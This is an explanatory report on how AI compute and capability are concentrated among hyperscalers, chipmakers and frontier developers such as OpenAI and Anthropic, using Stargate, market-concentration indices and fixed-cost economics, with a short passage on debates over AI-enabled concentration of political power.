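# Concentration of AI capability in a few companies and state-backed projects, with Stargate as the example

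## What does it mean for AI capability to be concentrated?

AI capability is concentrated when a few companies or governments hold most of what it takes to build and run the strongest AI systems, or decide who may use those systems and for what. Few organisations can afford the specialised chips, electricity, very large buildings, researchers and data required. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the five largest data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Governments increasingly help such companies to build more.

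Stargate, one of the largest of these building programmes, began in January 2025 as a venture of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI committed at the White House to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts (GW) of AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. By April 2026 it had signed contracts for that much capacity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and the name Stargate had come to refer to all of OpenAI's data-centre plans.

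### How chips, people and data become a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how a program turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers give the program examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the program makes mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, divides this work into stages. Teams first collect and clean text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators then process billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Accelerators are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Pre-training produces a base model with broad information but no particular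 purpose. In post-training, researchers and hired workers refine the model with further examples, human ratings of its answers and automatic rewards for correct mathematics or code. This stage needs less computing but much more labour. Finally, engineers combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

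Training is all of the work that produces the weights. Inference is running the finished model to answer a user or carry out a task. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every use. The cost of inference has risen since developers began to build reasoning systems, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer. Both training and inference require compute, the computing capacity used to develop and run AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and half for research and training. Much of the research and training half goes to experiments rather than final training runs.

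Inference matters for concentration because what an organisation can do with a model depends on how many copies it can run, as well as on the model's quality. Two organisations with identical weights are unequal if one can run a thousand copies at once and the other a million.

### Why the size of a data centre is given in gigawatts

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of accelerators and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet just over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Power therefore limits where owners can build a data centre and how many chips it can run, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calls it the most important measure to watch. One gigawatt is roughly Seattle's average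 power use. Power is also a practical measure because outsiders can estimate it from cooling equipment in satellite images and generators listed in permits, while owners often keep the number and type of their chips secret.

A figure in gigawatts can mean two different things. Facility power is the electricity that the whole site can draw. IT power is the part that reaches the computing equipment, after cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that facility power is 1.2 times IT power at most hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a particular site. Even IT power does not all go to accelerators, because servers also contain ordinary processors and servers need network equipment between them. Using the specifications of a recent Nvidia system, Epoch AI multiplies the overheads:

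1.53 (server) × 1.14 (other IT equipment) × 1.4 (facility) = 2.44

By these numbers, a site with 1 GW of facility power has about 710 megawatts (MW) of IT power, and the accelerators use about 410 MW of that. Epoch AI recorded 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power at Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, when two buildings were running.

Confusing the two measures can badly distort an estimate. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 but didn't specify which measure it meant. Epoch AI thinks it 90% likely that OpenAI meant IT power, which implies the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. If OpenAI meant the other measure, the total is only slightly more than one million.

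Those totals are in H100-equivalents, a unit that makes different accelerators comparable. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak (8-bit numbers are a compact format common in AI work), and so:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion

Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, though performance in use varies. Unlike gigawatts, this unit accounts for differences in how much computing chips do per watt. Epoch AI's estimates, published in late 2026, show that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any known AI data centre, at 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, had 946 MW and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's campus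 relies on the company's own Trainium2 chips, which do less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest generation.

It also matters whether a number describes a plan, a contract or a working site. OpenAI's 10 GW of contracts covers future capacity, while chips are running at Abilene, which has an estimated 824 MW of IT power in late 2026.

### Owning, using, directing and accessing

To say that a company "controls" AI can mean any of four things, and different parties may hold each of them.

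| Relation | What it consists of | Who holds it in OpenAI's case |
|---|---|---|
| Owning compute | Having title to the accelerators, alone or with investors | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave |
| Using compute | Running one's own research, training and inference on it | OpenAI |
| Directing a model | Deciding what the model will and will not do | OpenAI, within the law |
| Having access | Being able to put the strongest models to work | OpenAI's staff first, customers after a release |

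Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI would hardly appear in a ranking by ownership, but it may have ranked first by use at the end of 2025. The median estimate was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, against 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though the margins of error overlap too much to be sure of the order. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, but Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that DeepMind used less than half of them, because cloud customers and other parts of Google used the rest. An owner may even supply a direct competitor, as when xAI, the maker of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

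OpenAI continued to rent data centre capacity in 2026. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported the largest of the new leases in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. In November, Dina (2026) described a smaller one in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, for 457 MW of capacity over six years on chips from Nvidia's rival AMD. OpenAI has also begun to do more of the work itself. In *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, Constantin (2026) identifies a $30 billion site in Georgia as the first that OpenAI designed and led. This is a step towards controlling the building, which is separate from owning the chips inside. At Abilene, for instance, Oracle owns the chips, but a chip owner need not own or operate the facility.

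A developer directs a model mostly through software. During post-training it rewards the outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, and afterwards it adds filters and terms of use. Owning the chips gives a company no part in these choices. Oracle could hurt OpenAI a great deal by declining to renew a contract, but this would not let it decide which requests ChatGPT refuses. Open-weight models extend control beyond the developer, since anyone can download the parameters, retrain the model and run the altered copy as they choose.

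Epoch AI leaves open whether the computing capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models should count as OpenAI's. Microsoft runs the models on its own machines for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates this capacity at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI trained the models, but it may be unable to use those machines for its own research, and it has received no share of the revenue since a renegotiation in April 2026.

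Access is the hardest of the four to observe. Developers can use a model inside the company before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, which is known as internal deployment. In 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at the level of a human gold medallist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists internal deployment among the subjects that policymakers and the public know least about. Through internal deployment, a small group could have exclusive access to AI capabilities without any change in who owns the world's chips.

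### Market power and political power

Market power is the ability to set prices and terms that customers accept because they have no good alternative. A cloud company would have this power if it could charge more to rent out accelerators, or reserve them for favoured clients, without losing much business. High prices alone don't prove market power, because a rush of demand when supply is tight would raise prices even with many competing sellers. For example, the price of an hour of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was OpenAI's and Anthropic's rush for capacity in a tight market.

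Political power is the ability to make other people comply, or to escape the checks they would otherwise impose. States exercise it through laws, taxes, courts and police. A company would have it if officials had to do what it wanted, or could no longer enforce the law against it.

Concentrated AI capability does not automatically bring concentrated political power. A dominant firm can charge its customers more, but it cannot tax or arrest them, and a government can regulate the firm or break it up. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that having very good AI "doesn't automatically put you in charge of key institutions", although the organisation ranks the subject among the world's most pressing problems. People who hold power now will defend it, and no company yet earns as much as 1% of world output. Gaining political power would also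 require something more, such as seizing institutions, becoming wealthy enough to bypass them, or interfering with the public's ability to understand events.

Political power over AI can also exist without market power. A military agency that kept the strongest models to itself would have no market share, and competition law would do little to constrain it. In a state-corporate partnership, a government supplies land, money, permits, contracts or legal protection, and a company builds or operates the project. Political and market power may then support or check each other.

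### The dispute over concentration

Some researchers expect concentration to endanger democratic control. 80,000 Hours points out that large projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and anyone who needs that many to cooperate has to persuade them that the aim is at least tolerable. A company or government that could do the same work with AI systems would need far fewer people to agree. The danger grows if AI takes over AI research, because each generation of systems could then speed up the development of the next, a process often called an intelligence explosion, and put the leader too far ahead to catch. The leader's position might also be hard to reverse, because people gain little by striking when nobody needs their labour.

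Others expect competition to eliminate any lead. Developers can use distillation to train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which as few as 1,000 examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model. It adds that methods for spreading the work over several data centres have made many projects less dependent on one huge facility. Progress might also come to depend less on expensive pre-training, which would let more firms reach the frontier, and voters, courts and the press may respond in time. However, distillation requires an existing stronger model, so it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier. It also doesn't supply the compute needed to run a copied model on a large scale. The two camps disagree mainly on a factual question, whether a lead in AI research reinforces itself strongly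 enough to outpace imitation.

A third view is that some concentration makes safety easier. A developer without rivals has less reason to skimp on precautions, and if only one organisation has a model that could help make biological weapons, fewer people can misuse it. 80,000 Hours takes this argument seriously but doubts that it is decisive, because the race to become the sole developer could push the contestants into reckless bets. It also matters who has control, since stricter government oversight would make it harder for a company's executives to seize power with AI but could make it easier for the officials overseeing them.

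## How concentrated is each layer of the AI industry now?

The AI industry is much more concentrated towards the start of its supply chain. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another manufactures nearly all AI chips. Nvidia's designs account for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Five hyperscalers own 71% of that capacity, while OpenAI, probably the developer that uses the most, has only 10% to 15% of running capacity.

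Economists compare markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 4 × 25² = 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with a 40% share adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

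US antitrust agencies treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) explains that the agencies raised this threshold to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The second Trump administration kept the 2023 guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post. A high score is legal, but it makes mergers harder. If a merger would leave a market above 1,800 and add more than 100 points, the agencies can presume it is unlawful unless the companies show otherwise. When the guidelines were still a draft, PYMNTS criticised this test in *Two Bridges Too Far* as a return to outdated law.

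Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each step from minerals to models, with figures as of July 2026. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names, so the scores are minimums. The table uses these scores except in the rows for fabrication, accelerators and compute ownership, which rely on the calculations below.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
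| Lithography machines for advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC, perhaps 94% | about 8,900 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, about 66% | about 4,800 |
| Cloud services | top three firms, 63% together | 1,410 |
| Ownership of AI compute | Google, about 25% | 1,240 to 1,380 |
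| Use of frontier models on one platform | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 |

### Machines, factories, packaging and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines needed to print the most advanced chips at scale, which have features smaller than a virus. Akimitsu's sources for this monopoly date from 2021 and 2022, but ASML still held it in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

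Akimitsu reports that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge chip production. This is a country's share, and it comes from research published in 2021, although a note to the table dates all its numbers to 2025. Taiwan's share may have fallen since then, because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) has invested heavily in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. TSMC's own share is a better guide to how concentrated the industry is. Epoch AI finds that TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, including those designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restrict its access to TSMC. Huawei supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. If TSMC made all the rest, it had about 94% of the market, for an HHI of about 8,900.

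TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working accelerator. The 90% share is for CoWoS, TSMC's own name for its process, so the figure depends on which rival processes the analysts counted. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Akimitsu gives only the leader's share, about 57%, but the score implies that the other two have almost equal shares, because 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174.

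These two steps limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, rather than the production of the processors themselves, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A Micron executive called the memory shortage the worst mismatch of supply and demand in 25 years. The shortage also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and game consoles, which buy from the same three companies.

A concentrated input can do harm if its price rises or its supply is cut off. Akimitsu shows that which risk matters depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by only about 0.1%, but a manufacturer that cannot get the input cannot make the chip at all. China produces about 99% of primary gallium, for an HHI of 9,804, but gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so the main risk is a loss of supply. Memory, by contrast, is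 the most expensive component of an AI chip, so its three makers can affect the price of compute as well as the supply.

### Accelerators

Akimitsu attributes 86% of AI accelerators to one firm, evidently Nvidia. It gives no HHI, but that share alone would contribute 86² = 7,396 points. The figure is weakly sourced, because the text cites the 2021 research again while the table credits unnamed analysts. It is also unclear whether the 86% refers to revenue, units or computing capacity.

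Epoch AI puts Nvidia much lower, at about half of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and just over 66% of computing capacity. The data-graphics site Voronoi's *Ranked* gives a breakdown for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. From these numbers:

65.6² + 21.6² + 5.0² + 4.9² + 2.9² ≈ 4,820

Much of the gap between 66% and 86% may come from how the market is defined. Google and Amazon designed their chips mainly for their own data centres. If those chips are excluded, Nvidia's share of the remaining shipments rises to 89% and the HHI to about 8,000. Companies buying accelerators in 2025 therefore faced a market about as concentrated as packaging, though they could rent Google's or Amazon's chips through their clouds.

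More of Google's chips are now going to outside customers. Anthropic will have access to about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs from 2027, as reported in City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Broadcom, Google's TPU supplier, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about twice Google's number for the end of 2025. But Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so Google may only have kept its share.

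### Who owns the compute

The cloud score of 1,410 is a weak measure of concentration in AI, because it is based on revenue from cloud services of every kind, including ordinary websites and databases. Epoch AI, which measures AI compute directly, estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of that compute rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

No public register of chip owners exists, so Epoch AI starts from the sellers. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue and has repeatedly attributed about half of it to its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, such as one by the research firm Omdia that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips and Meta 224,000. It then compares the result with each company's capital spending. This check led it to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 from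 about 11% to about 13%. Large buyers also get discounts, so a dollar of their spending buys more chips than average:

chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers have 50% of the market and receive a discount of 5% to 10%, they get roughly 3% to 6% more chips per dollar. Epoch AI assigns TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers.

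Each of these inputs is uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges, and reports the median and the range that holds the middle 90% of results. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a median of almost 4 million H100-equivalents for Google's TPUs alone, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more computing power, because an error in the estimate of Nvidia's total sales would move both in the same direction.

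Epoch AI had earlier estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. In April 2026 it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other" owners, which inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Removing the duplicates raises the five companies' share from two-thirds to about 70%, which probably explains most of the difference between the two releases.

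The individual holdings allow an estimate of the HHI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents out of roughly 20 million. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) puts Microsoft at just under 3.5 million, Amazon at 2.5 million, Meta at 2.25 million and Oracle at just over 1 million. Together these make 14.25 million, or 71%, which matches Epoch AI's total. The five companies contribute:

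25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

Other owners hold the remaining 28.75%. Epoch AI thinks the cloud company CoreWeave is probably the next largest, with about 852,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.3%, while xAI had about 550,000. If no other owner exceeds 5%, the rest can add at most about 140 points, which puts the total between 1,240 and 1,380, equivalent to seven or eight equal-sized owners.

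This is well below the 1,800 line and less than a third of the score for accelerators. A merger adds twice the product of the two companies' shares, so Microsoft could buy Oracle without crossing the line, since that would add only 2 × 17.5 × 5 = 175 points. A merger of Google and Microsoft would add 875 points and take the total above 2,100. Regulators would probably define the market more narrowly, for example as compute for rent, which would exclude Meta because it has no cloud business.

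Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Meta alone, and Epoch AI found that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies that the country has about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world's total. Customs records suggest a similar share. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 release listed in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips.

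### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, whether they owned it or rented it.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence or difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | OpenAI's own figure of 1.9 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Unknown split of Google's chips |
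| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of 1.4 GW |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Unknown split of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of the Memphis data centres |

The evidence for OpenAI's number is stronger than the evidence for Anthropic's. Epoch AI checked OpenAI's number against the company's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which gave a similar 1.64 million. Anthropic's number rests on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its competitor look small. The memo put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Faster growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain part of the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus offers some support for Anthropic's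 number, because the campus had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic is probably its main or only user.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 31% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold. This share is too low because new chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, which would make the five developers' share 38%, and about 12 million if it takes two, which would make it 51%. The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's compute, unless installation was slow.

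Many users share the AI compute that does not go to frontier laboratories. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI guesses that Meta's frontier laboratory, like Google's, gets only about half of its parent company's chips. Both companies also use large models to choose advertisements and posts. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models use some of the remaining compute, as does work on images, biology and robotics.

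The HHI for the five developers alone is about 2,220, above the threshold used in merger review. This figure mostly reflects the decision to count only five firms, because any five-firm market has an HHI of at least 2,000.

Their order has probably changed since. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, more than it spent on cloud services in all of 2025, and its spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX now rents capacity to Google as well as to Anthropic.

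### Frontier models

The score of 1,150 for models is the least reliable in the table. Akimitsu took it from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many competing models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the activity and every other provider had less than 16%. Chinese developers' models had about 66% and American ones 33%. OpenRouter's customers want to switch between models, and many probably look for cheap ones. The data leave out the ChatGPT app and companies that buy directly from a developer. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, so the true distribution could be very different.

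Counting releases gives an even lower score. Of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Chinese organisations produced 79 and American organisations 68, and the HHI by developer was only about 490. But this method gives a developer's minor model the same weight as its best, and a sample of 164 "frontier" models must include many that were well behind the leaders. The same counts look highly concentrated by country. The HHI by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only 23 models through July.

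### Ties between the firms

The HHI is calculated as if every firm were independent, but all five hyperscalers are American and answer to the same government. If that government could direct their compute as a single fleet, their combined 71% share would count as one firm's, giving 71² = 5,041, almost four times the score for separate owners. This is an upper limit, because American companies compete with one another and can challenge the government in court, but the lower score gives no weight to their shared nationality.

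Investment also links companies that the index counts separately. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while competing with it. OpenAI and Anthropic also share sources of finance. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide the two developers with more than 20 GW of computing infrastructure by the end of 2028, and in June 2026 closed a first $35 billion in financing for Anthropic.

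Under long leases, one company owns the chips and another benefits from them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and sometimes assigns chips owned jointly with investors to a single company. The chips that Anthropic probably uses at the Indiana campus make up nearly a fifth of Amazon's holdings. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the Nvidia computing capacity Oracle bought in the first three quarters of 2025 went to the Stargate campus in Abilene, and so to OpenAI. These chips count towards Oracle's share, although Oracle cannot freely offer them to others during the contract.

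Competitors in one layer often depend on the same supplier in the layer before it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design competing accelerators, but a long stoppage at TSMC would cut off supply to all four. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's becomes less dependent on Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and memory from the same three companies.

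## Why does frontier AI favour a few large firms?

A developer has to pay for research and training before it can sell a model, and this cost does not depend on how many people use it, so a company with more customers has a lower cost per customer. Size also helps a developer to raise money, reserve scarce chips and attract researchers. Size may help even more if AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors.

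### Fixed costs

Suppose a developer spends F a year on developing models, sells q units of output and pays c to produce one more unit. Then:

average cost per unit = F/q + c

A unit might be a batch of answers of a certain length. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the fixed cost F is $10 billion and the cost of each additional unit c is $2. A developer that sells 10 billion units a year has an average cost of $1 + $2 = $3, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $5 + $2 = $7. At any price between $3 and $7, the larger company makes a profit and the smaller one loses money, even if their models are equally good.

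An F of $10 billion is realistic. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D), excluding salaries, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

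| Developer and period | Revenue | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $0.91 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $142 million | $38 million | $2.68 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $183 million | $9 million | $6.78 |

MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute per dollar of revenue as Anthropic did, and Z.ai spent more than seven times as much. The formula predicts this pattern, but young companies often spend ahead of their sales anyway, and Anthropic's figures come from press reports.

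A general-purpose model also spreads its cost over many kinds of work. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that one model can edit text, plan holidays, find errors in code and give health advice. Adapting it to each use costs much less than training another model.

### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. With the numbers above, a single developer would spend $10 billion on research and $24 billion on supplying 12 billion units, for a total of $34 billion. Two developers would need $44 billion to supply the same number, because each would pay for its own research.

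The same reasoning limits how many developers can survive. If n developers of equal size share a market of Q units at a price of p, they cover their fixed costs only if:

n ≤ (p − c) × Q ÷ F

At a price of $5 and a demand of 20 billion units, the market can support six developers. If each developer's fixed cost triples, the market can support only two, unless demand also triples. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems roughly tripled each year, which they call "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They also expect the market to grow, but leave open whether it or compute spending will grow faster.

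Korinek and Vipra were more confident in 2023 than a year later that the market would concentrate. The first version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), described a strong tendency towards natural monopoly at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. High fixed costs shut out people without billions to spend, but they did not stop Elon Musk, who founded xAI. Some smaller companies gave up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in this and similar deals.

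The argument is weaker if c is large, and inference took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. In 2024 it was less than a third of the company's compute spending, based on Epoch AI's figure of $1.8 billion for inference. An even split means that F/q equals c. Doubling the number of customers would then cut the average compute cost by 25%, and no amount of growth could cut it by more than 50%. A competitor half OpenAI's size with an equal research budget would still pay 50% more per unit, so size would remain an advantage.

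Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit the natural-monopoly argument better. It published them in October in its S-1, the prospectus a company files before first selling shares on an American exchange. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, 135% more than a year earlier. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, to $16.3 billion, so the cost of serving customers fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents. The drop reflects prices and the mix of products as well as cheaper computing, because it is measured per dollar of revenue and not per unit of service. OpenAI's costs may also look different because it serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, while businesses that pay by use bring in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

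Prices matter too. Korinek and Vipra wrote that in 2024 the leading developers charged barely enough to cover the cost of inference. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to c. In the example above, every developer would lose $10 billion a year at a price of $2. Online platforms lost money this way for years in the early 2000s before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Anthropic's prices are now well above its cost of inference, which helps it pay for research but also gives competitors room to undercut it.

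The fixed cost of developing models is also partly a choice. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the cost of serving customers leaves at least $6.5 billion, presumably mostly for research and training, compared with $4.1 billion of R&D compute in all of 2025. As Anthropic grew, it spent much of what it gained from its size on better models, which raised the amount competitors had to match.

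### Revenue, compute and better models

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a cycle in which compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. The article is a review without new data, but Anthropic's recent history allows a rough test of this cycle.

Anthropic's growth in early 2026 fits this cycle. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, and in April it agreed large expansions with Amazon and Google. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, but $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Most of the money for expansion still came from investors. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year,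 while a single funding round in May raised $65 billion. The cycle therefore depends on what investors expect a developer to earn, and those expectations can change long before a data centre has paid for itself.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic models that customers disliked and partly to a strong model from OpenAI. Growth of 45% in three months is still very fast. But much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who can leave with little or no notice, so a competitor with a better model can interrupt the cycle within months.

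Two other feedback loops are weaker in AI than they were for social networks or search engines. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when someone else signs up. Developers use data from their users to improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that such data can favour firms that are behind, if each additional batch adds much less than the last.

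Compute attracts researchers because people who can build frontier models prefer to work where they can run large experiments. Training more such researchers takes years. Korinek and Vipra find that new companies often have to hire from the leaders at a premium, which adds to F.

### Reserving chips and power in advance

New chip factories and power connections take years, so developers book capacity long before they need it. Anthropic has promised its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, it owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver. Estimates of all its commitments range from about $540 billion to $800 billion, partly because only some include chip leases. Tully's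 total is $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that.

A newcomer with no revenue can hardly sign long-term compute contracts, so it has to buy what is left on the short-term market. Short-term capacity is expensive even for a leading company. According to the investor research site Sacra, Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of costlier short-term compute.

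Long-term compute reservations can also ruin the company that makes them. As of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's own non-cancellable commitments. If demand fell, Anthropic would still owe the money and would probably have to sublet capacity or cut its prices, either of which would help smaller developers. Long contracts therefore concentrate compute while demand grows, but could spread it again if demand collapsed.

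### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Many of the largest suppliers of chips and cloud services also finance the developers that buy from them. In a typical deal, the supplier buys shares in a developer or lends it money, and the developer spends much of that money on the supplier's chips or data centres. The supplier gets a large customer and a share in its success, and the developer gets compute that it could not yet pay for from revenue.

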